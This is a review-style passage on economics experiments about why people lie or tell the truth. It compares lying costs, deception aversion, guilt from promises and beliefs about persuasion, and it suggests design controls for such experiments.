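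Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, found that participants who shared more money or cooperated more in other games were more averse to a lie that helped both players, but less averse to one that helped the listener at their own expense. Concern for others alone can't explain the first result, because it should make generous people more willing to tell a lie that helps both players. Both results could arise if generous people also tend to be more averse to lying itself, but a large enough benefit to the listener can outweigh that aversion when telling the truth would be selfish. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding of Kerschbamer and his co-authors that altruists were no more honest than others when a lie affected nobody else.

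### Lies that cost the listener nothing

A simpler approach is to fix the listener's payoff so that the sender's message cannot affect it. *Why do people tell the truth?* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2012) reports an experiment in which the sender saw a green or a blue circle and announced a colour. She earned 15 euros for announcing green and 14 for announcing blue, whatever she had seen. The listener always got 10 euros, made no decision and knew how the payments worked. Telling the truth after seeing a blue circle therefore cost the sender 1 euro.

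Selfishness, altruism and guilt all predict that nobody will announce blue. Of the 258 participants, 100 (about 39 per cent) chose to announce it when the circle was blue. López-Pérez and Spiegelman asked each participant what they would announce after each colour, which helps test another possible motive. Someone who announces blue because she feels awkward about earning 15 euros when the other person gets 10 should also announce it after a green circle.

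They also varied how common the blue circles were, to test whether people mind a lie less when the listener expects it. Blue circles made up a quarter of the total in one treatment and three-quarters in the other. If 61 per cent of people lie after seeing blue, about 17 per cent of "green" announcements are false in the first treatment and 65 per cent in the second. When most circles are blue, people who mind only unexpected lies should lie more, while people who care about looking honest should lie less because "green" is then so suspicious. The rates of truth-telling didn't differ significantly. This fits a cost that depends only on whether the statement is false, although the two motives might have cancelled each other out.

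Two other explanations remain. The first is that a lie still took 1 euro from the experimenters, and participants may have thought of them as a party to the game. Vanberg suggests this as a reason why people are more honest in tasks where they report to the experimenter than they were in his experiment. The second is that senders may dislike creating false beliefs. The design rules out lying costs that depend on the listener's pay, but a false "green" can still mislead him about the circle.

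### Changing the odds that a choice counts

To make the comparison fair, Gneezy carried out his choosers' decisions only 80 per cent of the time. In *Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022), Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger use such odds to test moral motives in general. They reason that a person who cares only about outcomes should make the same choice however likely it is to take effect.

As with the seller who faces a sceptical buyer, lower odds that a lie will affect the outcome reduce its expected gain and expected harm in the same proportion, but leave any unconditional cost of lying unchanged. If people become more honest as the odds fall, they must care about something besides the outcome.

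The advantage over the car sale is that the experimenter sets the probability and doesn't have to guess what the sender believes.

The test is informative only if the odds change people's choices. If they don't, the participants could all be consequentialists, or they could be a mixture of Kartik and Hurkens's two kinds, because people who would never lie don't change their choice with the odds either.

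If the experimenter throws away the message nine times out of ten, the sender may feel that she lies only in the tenth case, so her unconditional cost would shrink with the odds as well. It would be better to deliver the message every time and let chance decide whether the listener's choice or a fixed outcome determines the payments.

### Changing only the words

An experimenter can also keep the game the same and change only whether a message is literally false. Brown and colleagues did this in their experiment with beginners and experts, where some workers had to type "I am an expert" and others chose "Option B".

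The payments make this a clean comparison. When experts reported honestly, as they nearly always did, a beginner's false claim moved $2 from the third participant to the co-worker and did not change the beginner's own pay.

Beginners picked the truthful option 20 per cent of the time with neutral labels and 65 per cent of the time with explicit labels. Sixteen of the 24 workers with neutral labels chose the expert option in all ten paid rounds, compared with four of the 24 with explicit labels.

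In a second version of the game, workers could also decline to answer. This made truth-telling the safest choice for a beginner, since a false claim could now lose money if the co-worker declined. The risk was worth only 5 to 9 cents and had little effect by itself. Beginners with neutral labels chose the truthful option 27 per cent of the time, and those with explicit labels 51 per cent. Few of them declined to answer, even when declining would have let them avoid both the lie and the admission.

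The labels turned a choice into a lie, but some of the increase in honesty may come from a wish to follow instructions or to avoid looking like a liar. A beginner could infer from the label "I am a beginner" which choice the game's designer wanted, but not from "Option A". Participants also saw everyone's actions and payoffs after each round, so a worker who falsely typed "I am an expert" could expect others to find out.

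The experiment doesn't settle which of the two lying costs people have, either. Both *c × lie* and *c × lie × harm* are zero with neutral labels, because there is no lie, and positive with explicit labels, because there is a lie and somebody loses $2. The result shows that the factor *lie* belongs in the payoff. To find out whether *harm* belongs there too, the experimenters would have to repeat the comparison in a game where a false claim costs nobody anything.

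### When the truth is harder to tell

The chooser in Gneezy's control decides alone, and the other person just receives the money, whereas a sender has to talk someone into a bad decision. This difference could account for part of his result. Behnk and Reuben (2021), in *On Lies and Hard Truths*, argue that the two situations differ in more than the lie, so they gave the honest group a message to send as well.

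The listener chose among ten options. One paid both players 10 euros, and one paid the sender up to 17 euros and the listener 3. The other eight paid the sender 4 euros and the listener nothing. Only the sender knew what each option paid. In the lying condition, she could steer the listener to the unfair option by telling him that it would earn him more than the others. In the "hard truth" condition, she could only tell him that it would earn him 3 euros. A listener who believed her would still do well to take that option, since choosing at random among the other nine would earn him about 1.10 euros on average.

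Each sender chose between the fair and the unfair message at fourteen different prices, and her choices measure in euros how much she minded treating the listener badly. If senders also minded lying in itself, they should have demanded more to send the unfair message when it was a lie. They demanded less, 3.36 euros on average, compared with 4.34 euros when the message was true.

Most of this gap comes from a treatment in which the listeners knew what payments were possible and the senders delivered their messages in person. A sender who handed over a note saying "3 euros" faced a listener who knew at once that she had treated him unfairly, while one who lied was back at her desk before the listener found out. Behnk and Reuben suggest that the embarrassment of delivering an openly selfish message can be worse than the discomfort of lying.

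They had only about 19 senders in each group and warn that this last result needs more evidence. In the anonymous treatment, which is closest to Gneezy's, senders demanded 0.77 euros less for the lie, but the difference was not significant. Given the reported spread of the answers, the data are compatible with anything from about 2.10 euros less to 0.60 euros more, so an average lying cost of 50 cents could easily have gone undetected. The anonymous lie was also odd, because the message claimed that the option was the best for the listener but correctly stated that it paid 3 euros.

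Even so, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that a dislike of lying explains the whole gap between Gneezy's senders and choosers. Some of the gap may come simply from having to deal with another person.

### Lying out of envy

Concern for the listener can be a reason to lie as well as a reason to be honest. In the main experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, the sender told the listener whether an object was black or white, and chance decided whether each of them had any use for it. When the sender had no use for the object, she earned 20 points whatever the listener did, but the listener could earn 160 if he wanted the object and knew its colour.

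A selfish sender would be indifferent in this situation, and even a tiny lying cost should have made her honest. Yet senders lied in about a third of these cases. Confusion can't explain all of these lies. When the sender wanted the object and the listener didn't, honesty benefited both, and only 17 per cent of messages were false.

Cabrales and colleagues explain the lies with a payoff that includes both envy and a cost of lying. The sender loses α for every point by which the listener earns more than she does, and she loses *L* if she sends a false message. If the listener wants the object and believes the truth, he gets 160, which is 140 more than she gets. If he believes a lie, he gets 50, which is only 30 more. The lie therefore reduces her loss from envy by 110α, and she tells it if this is more than *L*. With an α of 0.5, she would lie unless *L* was above 55 points, or about 1.40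 euros.

The experiment measured envy and lying costs separately. Envious participants, identified by how they divided money in other games, told the truth 13 to 14 percentage points less often in the second half of the experiment when they had nothing to gain from lying. The lying cost from the earnings task made no difference in these cases, which may only mean that a small cost has the same effect on an indifferent sender as a large one. But when both players wanted the object, each step up the five-step scale of lying costs made a truthful message about 7 percentage points more likely.

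The authors sorted senders by the formula that best described their choices. For 38 per cent, that formula combined social preferences (envy or generosity) with a lying cost. Another 31 per cent looked selfish, 19 per cent fitted social preferences alone, and 12 per cent fitted a lying cost alone, though this last group behaved so erratically that the label means little.

One result fits none of these formulas well. In a separate treatment, the sender never had any use for the object, and everybody knew it. Senders told the truth more often, although their payments were the same as before. Listeners also trusted them more, which should have made lying more attractive to an envious sender. Perhaps people who sometimes have good reason to lie get used to lying and keep doing it when the reason is gone.

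An experimenter who left out envy would see senders in this game lie for no gain and wrongly infer that they had no lying cost. Many of them had one but lied anyway to keep someone else from getting ahead.

### The controls a test needs

The basic design has four parts: the sender can get the better outcome with or without a lie, and with or without harm to the listener. Take a sender with a *w* of 0.3 and a *c* of 0.4, and a harm of 1. The table shows the least she would have to gain before choosing the selfish outcome:

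| | Unconditional cost | Harm-based cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lie, no harm | 0 | 0 |
| No lie, harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lie, no harm | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lie, harm | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only a harmless lie can distinguish minding the lie from minding the listener's loss. Tests that compare harmful lies with harmful choices, such as Gneezy's and Behnk and Reuben's, cover the second and fourth rows, where the numbers are the same. The white-lie and coloured-circles experiments cover the third row.

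To read such a table correctly, an experimenter also needs to:

- Give the honest group a message to send and a listener who acts on it, so that the lie is the only thing that changes.
- Measure the cost in money, by offering several prices. Percentages mislead here. The gap between Gneezy's choosers and senders was 30 points in the first treatment and 25 in the second, but these gaps come from groups in which very different numbers of people were tempted.
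- Ask senders how likely the listener is to follow the message, and pay them for accurate answers. In Vanberg's replication, three-quarters of the truth-tellers expected the listener to pick another number.
- Match the odds that a choice takes effect across all four parts.
- Measure social preferences separately, including envy, with choices that involve no messages.
- Keep the experimenter's own costs the same whether people lie or not, for instance by giving the money that a liar takes to another participant when she is honest.
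- Decide who will find out about the lie, and when, and keep this constant. If the listener learns of it face to face, the result may measure embarrassment.
- Check that participants regard the false message as a lie and not as a recommendation or a move in a game.
- Recruit enough people. The test asks whether the effect of a lie is larger when it does harm, which is a difference between two differences. Detecting one as large as a simple gap between two groups takes twice as many people in each group, and there are four groups to fill.

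## Testing whether people mind lying or misleading

When a seller calls a bad car "good" and the buyer believes her, she has made a false statement and left him with a false belief. A seller who refuses to do this may object to the false statement or to the false belief. To separate the two objections, an experimenter needs cases in which the truth misleads, or in which a sender can mislead without saying anything false. Comparing harmful lies with harmless ones doesn't separate them, because the true message would usually also inform the listener.

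### Telling the truth to a listener who won't believe it

An experimenter can miss such cases. In Gneezy's game, the sender recommends one of two options. If she expects the listener to do the opposite of what she says, she can get the option she wants by honestly recommending the other one. A researcher who counts lies would record her as honest.

Matthias Sutter tested for this in 2009. After senders had chosen a message in Gneezy's game, he asked them which option they expected the listener to pick. A sender who told the truth but expected the listener to pick the other option seemed to be using the truth to deceive him. A sender who lied but expected the listener not to follow her message seemed to be steering him towards the option that was better for him. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) reports that Sutter found around 30 per cent of senders aimed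 to deceive by telling the truth.

Expectations affect ordinary lies too. In *Beliefs and truth-telling*, Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl (2012) used a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss. They found that senders lied more when they expected the listener to trust them, as a sender who only wanted money would.

Sutter's question has two weaknesses. A sender who has just lied may claim that she expected not to be believed, because this makes the lie look kind. And a sender who always tells the truth may simply think that people are not very trusting. She would then be counted as a deceiver even though she did not intend to deceive anyone.

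Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues added another game to catch both problems. Their 593 American senders played Gneezy's game and answered Sutter's questions. They also played a version in which the listener made no choice and the sender's message determined which option both players got. A sender can't gain from being disbelieved in this version, so one who wants the selfish option has to lie to get it. Biziou-van-Pol and others used a passive listener for a similar reason in their experiment on white lies and generosity.

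The first two columns of the table give the message and the expectation in Gneezy's game, and the last two show what the same people did in the extra game, where their message determined the payments.

| Message | Expected the listener to follow it | Senders | Then lied | Then told the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Yes | 233 | 56 | 177 |
| True | No | 68 | 41 | 27 |
| False | Yes | 223 | 187 | 36 |
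| False | No | 69 | 51 | 18 |

Under Sutter's method, the 68 senders in the second row and the 223 in the third count as deceivers, or 49.1 per cent of all senders. The new method excludes 27 of the 68 because they told the truth even when doing so was certain to lose them the better option. It adds the 51 senders who had seemed to lie out of kindness but lied again for their own benefit, and the 56 in the top row who claimed to expect trust but then lied. This raises the share of deceivers to 62.5 per cent.

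The 56 are the hardest to judge. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspect that most of them had been trying to deceive with the truth and hid this when asked. But lying also paid more in the other game, where the sender's message settled the payments. Suppose a sender thinks that 80 per cent of listeners follow advice and the rest do the opposite. In Gneezy's game, she gets her preferred option 80 per cent of the time if she lies and 20 per cent if she tells the truth, so the lie is worth 60 per cent of the difference between the options. In the other game, the lie is worth the whole difference. A sender whose lying cost falls between these amounts would tell the truth in Gneezy's game and lie in the other, even if she wasn't trying to deceive with the truth. The researchers looked for signs that uncertainty about the listener affected what senders said and found none, which counts against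 this explanation. If none of the 56 were trying to deceive with the truth, the share of deceivers would be 53 per cent.

The sums were also tiny. The sender gained 5 pence from getting the better option in two of the three payment schemes, which copied Gneezy's, and 50 pence in the third.

Some of the results support Gneezy's original finding. Lying again fell, from 50.5 to 35 per cent, when the listener stood to lose more, while the share of senders who expected listeners to follow their message barely changed, from 77 to 80 per cent. So the drop doesn't seem to come from senders switching to deceptive truths. Most of those who tried to mislead with the truth would have failed, because 87 per cent of listeners took the option the message recommended.

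The more important limit for a modeller is that Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues define a sender as deceptive if she aims to lead the listener to a worse outcome. Their method therefore identifies people who are willing to use a message to take money from the listener. It can't show whether the other senders were protecting his money or avoiding giving him a false belief.

### Lying in order not to deceive

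The clearest sign that someone minds misleading others is that she lies to avoid misleading them. An unconditional lying cost can't produce such a lie, because it only favours telling the literal truth.

An invented game shows how choices alone can reveal an aversion to deceiving, as they do in the game that Elmshauser and colleagues designed.

A card is red or blue with equal probability, and the listener gets a message that names a colour. Nine times in ten, the message comes from a computer that always names the wrong colour. Otherwise it comes from a person who has seen the card. The listener knows all this, but not who wrote his message. Both players get a fixed payment, and a human sender pays 10 pence if she names the wrong colour.

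Suppose the card is red. If the sender truthfully says "red", the listener should be at least 90 per cent sure that it is blue, however he thinks human senders behave, because the computer's messages far outnumber theirs. If she says "blue", he should be at least 90 per cent sure that it is red.

A selfish sender says "red" to save 10 pence. A sender with an unconditional lying cost does the same, and has the further reason that "blue" would be a lie. Social preferences and guilt don't affect the choice, because the listener's payment is fixed. Only a sender who minds causing false beliefs has a reason to give up 10 pence to say "blue". If her deception cost is *d* times the probability that the listener assigns to the wrong colour, lying reduces that cost by at least 0.8*d*. She will therefore lie if 0.8*d* is more than 10 pence plus any lying cost she has.

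The experimenter doesn't need to ask her what she thinks the listener believes. It is enough that she thinks he understands the computer's rule.

One could object that a sender in such a game may treat "blue" as a code for red, much as "Madam is not at home" can be a code for not wanting visitors, and so may not feel that she is lying. Her choice would still show that she cares what the listener believes, since she pays to inform him, but not that she minds deceiving more than she minds lying.

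Elmshauser and colleagues varied their laboratory game in several ways and still found people lying to avoid deceiving. Their structural estimate that 30 per cent of participants were deception-averse comes from fitting a model of preferences to people's choices, so it depends on which preferences the model allows as well as on the choices themselves.

Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, a model whose only moral term is *c × lie* leaves out something that matters to about three people in ten. It would still predict their behaviour well enough in most games, because listeners normally believe a true statement, so a sender who wants the listener to have accurate beliefs has to be honest. The modeller would attribute her honesty to a lying cost, and would then mispredict what she does when the listener expects exaggeration. For example, a referee who calls a merely good candidate "excellent"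 because employers always subtract a grade would appear to have no scruples about lying.

The other 70 per cent may still mind lying, and the 30 per cent who are deception-averse may also have a lying cost. In the card game, someone with a *d* of 50 pence and a *c* of 40 pence could well say "red" and mislead the listener, because lying would cost her 50 pence and might save her only 40. Counting the people who lie to inform would miss her, although she minds deceiving quite a lot.

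### Misleading without lying

The opposite approach is to study deception without a lie. *Deceptive Communication*, a 2021 working paper by Despoina Alempaki, Valeria Burdea and Daniel Read, compares a direct lie with three ways of evading the truth, using about 2,400 British participants as senders.

A wheel had 11 red and 9 blue segments, and the sender could not see the colour of 6 of the 20. After the wheel stopped, the listener got a message and had to guess the colour of the segment it stopped on. He earned £2 if he was right and £1 if he was wrong. The sender earned £2 if he guessed red and £1 if he guessed blue, whatever the actual colour was. She chose the message only when she could see that the segment was blue. In all other cases she had no reason to deceive him, so the computer sent a message for her.

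Each sender could either say "The segment is BLUE" or send one alternative message, which varied between senders. The alternative was the lie "The segment is RED", a claim not to know the colour, a statement that the segment "was more likely to be RED than BLUE", or a blank message. The statement about likelihood was true, because the wheel had more red segments, but it was hardly relevant when the sender could see the segment. Claiming not to know the colour was also a lie, though not about the colour itself.

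The computer sent the same kinds of message when the sender had no choice, so any of the four alternatives might have come from the computer and not from the sender's choice. The numbers on the wheel made this equally likely for each alternative. Only a sender who saw blue could ever say "BLUE", so nobody could deceive by telling the truth.

In the first experiment, the listener never found out whether an evasive sender had known the colour. In a later experiment, senders knew that the listener would find out. These are the shares of senders who chose the alternative to the honest message. Alempaki and colleagues report the two figures for silence, and the others can be calculated from their test statistics to within about a percentage point.

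| Alternative to the truth | Evasion stays hidden | Listener finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct lie | 45% | 41% |
| Claimed ignorance | 51% | 45% |
| Partial truth | 56% | 50% |
| Silence | 54% | 45% |

When evasion stayed hidden, senders chose partial truth and silence more often than the direct lie. This fits a cost of false statements, since neither partial truth nor silence contains a falsehood. However, the differences among the three evasions were small and became significant only when the researchers controlled for other factors, above all how many other senders each person thought would deceive.

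Senders who chose evasion gave up expected money to avoid the direct lie, so better odds of success don't explain their preference. The researchers paid senders for accurate guesses about how listeners would react, and senders expected the direct lie to work better than silence or claimed ignorance. They were right. After controlling for beliefs and other characteristics, listeners were about 25 percentage points less likely to guess red after silence than after the direct lie, and 13 points less likely after the partial truth.

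When senders knew that the listener would find out, silence lost its clear advantage over the direct lie, but partial truth kept most of its advantage. This suggests that keeping quiet appeals to people partly because nobody can prove anything. The two experiments took place seven weeks apart, so comparisons between the columns are less reliable than comparisons within them.

The wish to escape exposure may also reconcile this experiment with that of Behnk and Reuben, whose senders seemed to find a lie easier than a hard truth. In both experiments, senders leaned towards the message that hid more. When Behnk and Reuben's senders delivered their messages in person, the lie hid the unfairness for a while. In the wheel experiment, the direct lie was the message that the payoffs could expose.

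Alempaki and colleagues distinguish the costs of deceiving at all, saying something false, strongly influencing the listener's belief, and looking dishonest. In their framework, all four alternatives deceive equally, so comparing them can't measure the cost of deceiving. The choices of senders who refused to evade are better evidence of that cost.

When nobody would find out, 56 per cent of senders chose the partial truth. The other 44 per cent said "BLUE", although the alternative was true and they could expect to earn more from it. An unconditional lying cost does not explain this choice. Turning the direct lie into a partial truth changed the choices of only about one sender in ten. These figures suggest that the falsehood matters, but that most of the honesty in this game comes from something else.

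A listener who wrongly guessed red lost £1, so senders may have refused to send the partial truth out of concern for his earnings rather than an aversion to deceiving him. To separate the two motives, the experimenters could pay the listener a fixed amount and ask him to report what he believed. If senders still refused to send the partial truth, concern for his earnings could not be the reason.

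The low popularity of feigned ignorance is also a little hard to explain with theories in which only beliefs matter. Many senders on the wheel pretended to be uninformed, like the adviser in Khalmetski's model. But senders expected silence and claimed ignorance to influence listeners about equally, and even with the controls, they were more willing to stay silent than to claim ignorance. A small aversion to falsely saying "I don't know" would account for the difference.

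### Keeping a promise that someone else made

Even when people mind creating false beliefs, their reasons may differ. Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust me*, note that someone who sends a misleading message may feel guilty about disappointing the person who acts on it, or may dislike deceiving an unsuspecting person on principle. Researchers have separated these motives most fully by studying promises. A promise is a statement about what the speaker will do, so she can make it false later by breaking it. She may keep it because she gave her word or because the other person is counting on her.

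Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued for the second explanation in a 2006 paper. In their experiment, one player could end the game with $5 each or leave the decision to a partner. The partner could then keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. Because the roll could fail, a first player who got nothing couldn't be sure that the partner had been selfish. When partners could send a written message beforehand, many made promises, and the share who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 per cent.

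In the guilt explanation, a promise matters because it raises what the partner thinks the first player expects. Suppose she thinks he expects $7. Keeping the $14 disappoints him by $7, while rolling disappoints him by $7 only one time in six, so rolling reduces his average disappointment by $5.83. Rolling costs her $4, so she rolls if the guilt she feels for each dollar of disappointment, *g*, is above 0.69. If a promise raises the expectation to $9, rolling reduces his average disappointment by $7.50 and the threshold falls to 0.53. A partner with a *g* of 0.6 would therefore roll only if she had promised.

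But she would also roll if she disliked breaking her word and didn't care what anyone expected, because a promise both creates an obligation and raises the other player's expectations. Asking partners what they think the other player expects doesn't separate the two motives, because people who plan to be generous may assume that others expect generosity.

In 2008, Christoph Vanberg found a way to separate the two. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. He then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to be hopeful with or without a switch, but after a switch, someone other than the decider had made the promise.

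Roughly three in four deciders chose to roll for a partner they had made a promise to, but only a little over half did so when the promise had come from someone else. Guilt over disappointed hopes cannot by itself explain why the switch made a difference. Barton cites the result as evidence that people prefer to keep their word, and he models this preference as a cost that depends only on the message.

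Deciders had chatted with the original partner but not with the new one, so loyalty to an acquaintance could also explain some of the difference.

Later experiments gave mixed evidence on whether other people's expectations matter. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer reported in 2017 that people who had made a promise were more likely to keep it when chance had given the other person better grounds to count on it. The promise stayed the same and only the expectation varied. Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues had found in 2010 that telling people what their partners expected made almost no difference to how generously they behaved, but their games did not rely on promises to create those expectations.

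These results are compatible if people feel responsible mainly for hopes that they have raised themselves. A promise would then give a partner a special claim that high hopes alone do not. In a payoff, this would be a cost of the form *broken promise × disappointment*, perhaps with a flat cost for breaking one's word. The product has the same structure as the harm-based cost, *lie × harm*, and neither a pure guilt term nor a pure lying term can replace it.

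The wording of a promise also affects whether people lie. *The aversion to lying* (2009) describes an experiment in which a seller with private information about her skill could write to a buyer. Some sellers could write freely, while others had to use set phrases that made weaker or stronger promises. The aversion to lying increased with the strength of the promise and the size of the lie, and free messages produced the fewest lies. A fixed cost for each false statement can't explain the effect of the promise's strength. Guilt could explain it if buyers expect more after a stronger promise, and so could a cost that grows with how firmly the speaker vouches for her statement.

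### Telling the truth because it is more convincing

All of these explanations assume that honesty costs the sender money. If she thinks the receiver is more likely to believe the truth than a lie, she may be honest because she expects to earn more that way.

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia measured this belief by having 100 students each record two short videos, one about a real news story and one about an invented story. The students earned $10 for a video if a viewer believed it. They expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56 and 52 per cent, so true videos had almost no advantage. Students who expected their false video to be convincing fooled no more viewers than the other students did.

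Students chose between making a true video, which paid $10, and a false one, which paid $20. Far more of them lied when the money didn't depend on a viewer. The researchers take this difference as a sign that beliefs about persuasion explain much of the honesty and that pure lying aversion isn't a main reason for it in this setting.

The comparison exaggerates the role of those beliefs, however, because the two groups faced very different gains from lying. With guaranteed payment, a false video brings in $10 more than a true one. When the money depends on the viewer, a student with the average beliefs expects 0.51 × $20 = $10.20 from lying and 0.67 × $10 = $6.70 from telling the truth, a difference of only $3.50. If she knew the real success rates, she would expect $10.40 and $5.60, a difference of $4.80. So $5.20 of the $6.50 fall in the gain from lying comes from viewers rejecting nearly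 half of all videos, and the other $1.30 comes from her overestimating how much more often viewers accept true videos than false ones.

A student with a lying cost of $7 would tell the truth in one group and lie in the other even if she judged her chances perfectly. A student with the average beliefs and no lying cost should have lied in both, unless she disliked risk. Her belief that the truth persuades would reduce the money she expected to lose by being honest, but not to zero. The paper's calculations reconcile the results by combining these beliefs with moderate lying costs and risk aversion.

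A better control would keep the gamble but remove the viewer. The experimenter could pay one group if a viewer believes them, and pay another by lottery, with a 51 per cent chance of $20 for a false video and a 67 per cent chance of $10 for a true one. Both groups would then face the same expected gains and risks. A third group could have equal odds for either video, such as 55 per cent. If this group lied more than the lottery group with unequal odds, the difference would show how much of people's honesty depends on the truth having better odds.

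Another solution is to use a game in which the sender can't get what she wants by telling the truth. On the wheel, a sender who saw blue and said so steered the listener away from the guess that paid the sender more, so she had nothing to gain from being believed.

Where neither is practical, the experimenter can ask senders how likely the listener is to believe a true message and a false one, and should ask about both, not just the one they sent. It is safer to ask before senders choose, or to ask a separate group of similar people. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia asked students about persuasion after they had chosen, and the group in which most had lied for guaranteed money rated true videos about 8.5 percentage points less convincing than the other groups did. Those students may have adjusted their opinion of the truth to suit what they had just done.
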